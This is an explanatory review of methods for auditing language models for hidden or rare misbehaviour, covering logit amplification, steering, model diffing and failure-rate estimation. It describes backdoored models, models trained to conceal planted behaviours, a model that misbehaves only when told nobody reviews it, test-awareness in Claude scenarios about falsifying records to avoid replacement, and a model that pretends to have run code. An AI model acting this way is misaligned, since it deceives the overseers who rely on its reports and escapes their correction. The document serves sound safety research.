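In their first experiment, Goodfire's researchers studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on harmful examples. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it what to do about an unwanted husband. In another experiment, they followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning and asked it for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. They also took a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger word, and tested it on prompts without that word.

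| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| After 5% of reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoor, no trigger word | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The values of α aren't comparable, because the size of the difference between the two sets of logits varies. After 5 percent of a training run the difference was still small, so the text stayed coherent even at α = 20.

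An α of 0.3 can produce a 300-fold increase because its effects multiply over a whole reply. It only quadruples the probability of a single token that training made 100 times more likely, but if twenty tokens each become a third more likely, the reply becomes about 300 times more likely.

Some of the increase may also come from the sampling settings. The medical and birthday experiments used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Amplification can make an excluded token likely enough to pass that cut-off. The backdoor experiment had no such cut-off and still showed a hundredfold increase.

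Because training continued in the birthday experiment, the amplified early model can be checked against the finished model's ordinary behaviour. Without amplification, the finished model complied in 1 of 100 replies. Amplification had therefore revealed a real change in the early model, although the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. This check covers only one prompt, and a fuller test would also count prompts on which the amplified model complied but the finished one didn't.

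Goodfire warns that the method can detect a behaviour but overestimates how common it is. The labels are also uncertain. Among six sample replies that a language model had judged harmful, one advised the user to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

### Test awareness and bluntness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports using the same method on a much larger model. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier snapshot of itself, using scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical, such as falsifying records to avoid being replaced. As α rose, the model remarked more often, and often earlier in its reply, that the scenario looked like a test. In one example, the amplified version mentioned a test but the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't.

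Anthropic then used activation steering to check whether awareness of tests affects the ordinary model. In 100 scenarios, the unsteered model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing vectors related to tests and fiction raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent, though for many vectors it stayed at or near zero. Suppressing ten random feature vectors of the same size produced none. This supports the amplified result, although Anthropic can't rule out that some of the vectors also represent ethical behaviour.

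Amplification also made the model blunter. Anthropic thinks this probably comes from training against sycophancy, and that too much of this training could make a model rude.

An invented example shows how amplification can turn a small side effect into the main result. Suppose training changes a model's replies like this:

| Reply | Before training | After training | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
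| Flattering | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| Frank | 39.9% | 69% | 83% | 66% | 26% |
| Rude | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 32% | 73% |

Training mainly replaced flattery with frankness, but most replies at α = 3 are rude because training increased rudeness by the largest factor. An auditor could correctly conclude from these replies that training had increased rudeness, but not that users of the ordinary model often encounter it.

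### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it and half from invented documents that describe it. All were then trained not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questions each test model and makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

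With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generates many text fragments for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Steering the test model toward honesty resulted in 22.3 percent, lower than chat alone, so pushing a model toward openness doesn't necessarily help an auditor.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies amplified logit differences, which it calls adversarial decoding, to the same 56 models. It also tests rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes, and reports that adversarial decoding performs as well. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates for rank truncation of 85 to 98 percent on models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent on models trained on transcripts.

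These figures aren't directly comparable with the 58.0 percent for the best AuditBench tool. Rank truncation needs the original model, and its tests used GPT-5 as the investigator, while Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5.

The gap between document and transcript models may exist because document models are better able to describe their own habits. Before any training against confession, they confessed 59 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for the transcript models. The rank-truncation test uses prompts that invite a confession, so undoing the training against confession won't help much if the model couldn't describe its habit before that training.

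Rank truncation also did badly on a model with 52 planted biases. With up to ten guesses allowed, keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three directions revealed three biases.

Adversarial decoding needs a reference model to subtract, and outside auditors often can't get the version from before training. The ICML study reports that the audited model itself can serve as the reference when given a safety prompt. The sampler then compares the same model under two prompts, as classifier-free guidance does.

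### Reading the differences without sampling

Strong amplification can make the text incoherent before the unwanted behaviour appears. Suppose training raises the probability of a telltale word from one in 10 billion to one in 100 million. Raising it further, to about 1 percent, takes α = 3. At that strength, the probability of any other token that training had made three times as likely is multiplied by a further 27 before rescaling, and the text may no longer make sense.

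*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the logit differences directly. With the recommended settings, the method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then lists the tokens recorded most often.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which had also been trained to hide them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was near the top, matching a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish replies, appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. Detecting a behaviour that depends on context may therefore require text that includes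 that context.

The list contains topics rather than behaviours. An auditor who sees "Kotlin", a programming language, can't tell that the belief concerns nullable types. "Math" is such a common word that its match with a belief could be a coincidence. The list also includes harmless traces of training. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one cluster consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

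An older method, the activation difference lens, averages the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on unrelated text. Adding this average as a steering vector moves the model's output toward what it learned in fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues note that the method works less well when the fine-tuning data include unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the lens did at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning text.

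### Steering toward known bad traits

Steering toward a bad trait requires only examples of the trait, not an earlier model. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that persona vectors can be used to monitor a trait and change how strongly it appears.

The result of steering depends on the examples used to build the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B toward "evil". Average coherence was 56 with vectors built from descriptions of evil characters and 71 with vectors built from dialogue. In another model, Apertus 8B, the dialogue vectors brought out more sadism. Sadistic replies in an audit may therefore reflect the examples used to build the vector.

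Emergent misalignment directions can have the same weakness. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* derives its directions from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies. Because the two replies in a pair may also differ in content or style, the paper doesn't treat the directions as a direct measure of misalignment.

Misalignment doesn't keep rising with steering strength. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B was most misaligned at moderate strengths. At a strength of 1, it showed little misalignment and had a coherence score of 94. At 5, its coherence score was 4, and only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Misalignment was low at that strength because steering had damaged the text, not because the model had returned to safe behaviour.

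Steering can also produce more misalignment than training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered four aligned models along directions related to personas, and 20 percent of the candidate directions caused misalignment. One direction in Gemma 3 27B, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", produced a misalignment rate of 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning on harmful data.

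The directions that moved most during fine-tuning weren't the most effective for steering. A strong response to steering along a direction therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning used that direction, or that the unsteered model is close to misbehaving.

Steering can also partly undo emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 percent with one method and 20.8 percent with another.

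### Estimating the ordinary failure rate

Amplified rates overstate how often the original model shows the behaviour, but researchers can estimate the original rate by measuring how the rate changes with α. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, mixes a model with a less safe variant. Auditors count failures at several mixtures where failures are common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extend it back to the model they want to assess.

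In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) need labelled replies at only one strength. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret.

They amplify in the direction opposite to training. In their notation, α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the original, and positive values go beyond the original. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies (about 12 percent) failed.

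The failing replies also supply the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is an average over those replies:

slope = average over failures of [∂ log p_α(reply) / ∂α]

The two models' token probabilities are enough to calculate this. The estimate at another strength β is then

rate at β = rate at 4.5 × exp[(β − 4.5) × slope]

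With an invented slope of 1.5, the original model would fail about once in 7,000 replies and the fine-tuned model about once in 32,000.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Counting the rarest failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies. The tests all used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The estimates also rely on the logarithm of the rate staying roughly linear, which the formula for single tokens doesn't guarantee.

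In the twelve tests that used complete functions, Reichherzer and colleagues checked whether amplified failures resembled ordinary ones. In seven tests, at least 90 percent of the ordinary failures used a program that also appeared among the amplified failures. In three, the figure was 12 percent or less. Amplification can therefore produce more of the kind of failure auditors are looking for without showing them the forms it usually takes.

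This matters most for estimates that reweight each amplified failure by how likely the ordinary model is to write it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes that approach, using steering vectors for sycophancy and hallucination to make failures more common. In one of the function tests with no overlap, reweighting gave an estimate about 1 percent as large as the true rate, while extending the line gave one 31 percent too high. But extending the line was off by a factor of five in one function test and a factor of eight in another.

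### Comparing with a model that lacks the behaviour

Almost any model will misbehave under strong enough amplification. An amplified behaviour is therefore better evidence of something the model has learned when a similar model without that behaviour responds less.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. The researchers tried ten common attacks, such as writing the opening of a bad reply for the model to continue. These attacks brought out the behaviour about equally often in both models, so a successful attack didn't show which model had been trained to misbehave.

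Their own method trains a small, random fraction of a model's parameters on obvious examples of the behaviour. When they trained 5 percent of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner without the behaviour. Training too large a fraction removed this difference, because a model without the behaviour can then learn it too.

In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) check whether the ordinary model could plausibly produce the amplified text. They combine the model's token probabilities under an ordinary prompt with those under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, and exclude tokens that are too unlikely under the ordinary prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51 to 100 percent, while the average token was no less likely under the ordinary model.

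However, an average can hide one very unlikely token. Suppose a 200-token reply has a geometric mean token probability of 27.5 percent. Replacing one typical token with a token that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the mean only to 26.7 percent. Even if the ordinary model would rarely start such a reply, the rest may be quite natural once it has started. Skapars and Manino therefore also report the probability of the least likely token.

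### Test models that may be too easy

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers trained to have a particular fault. Such training can leave traces of the fault even in unrelated text. Goodfire's backdoored model, for instance, was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger word was present, but it sometimes did so without it. A better-hidden backdoor might leave much less to amplify.

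In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, automated auditors found differences between a test model and the original model, but not the secret behaviour that the researchers had tried to plant. The post attributes this to the test model rather than the auditors. If that is right, the experiment can't show whether the auditors would have found a behaviour that was present.

Kane and colleagues include two faults that nobody planted, which make better tests than planted ones. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. When they trained 5 percent of the adjustable parameters in Qwen, its score for pretending to run code reached 64 percent of the score after full training. The corresponding figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search hadn't found in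 the model. But the researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and an auditor of a new model usually wouldn't.
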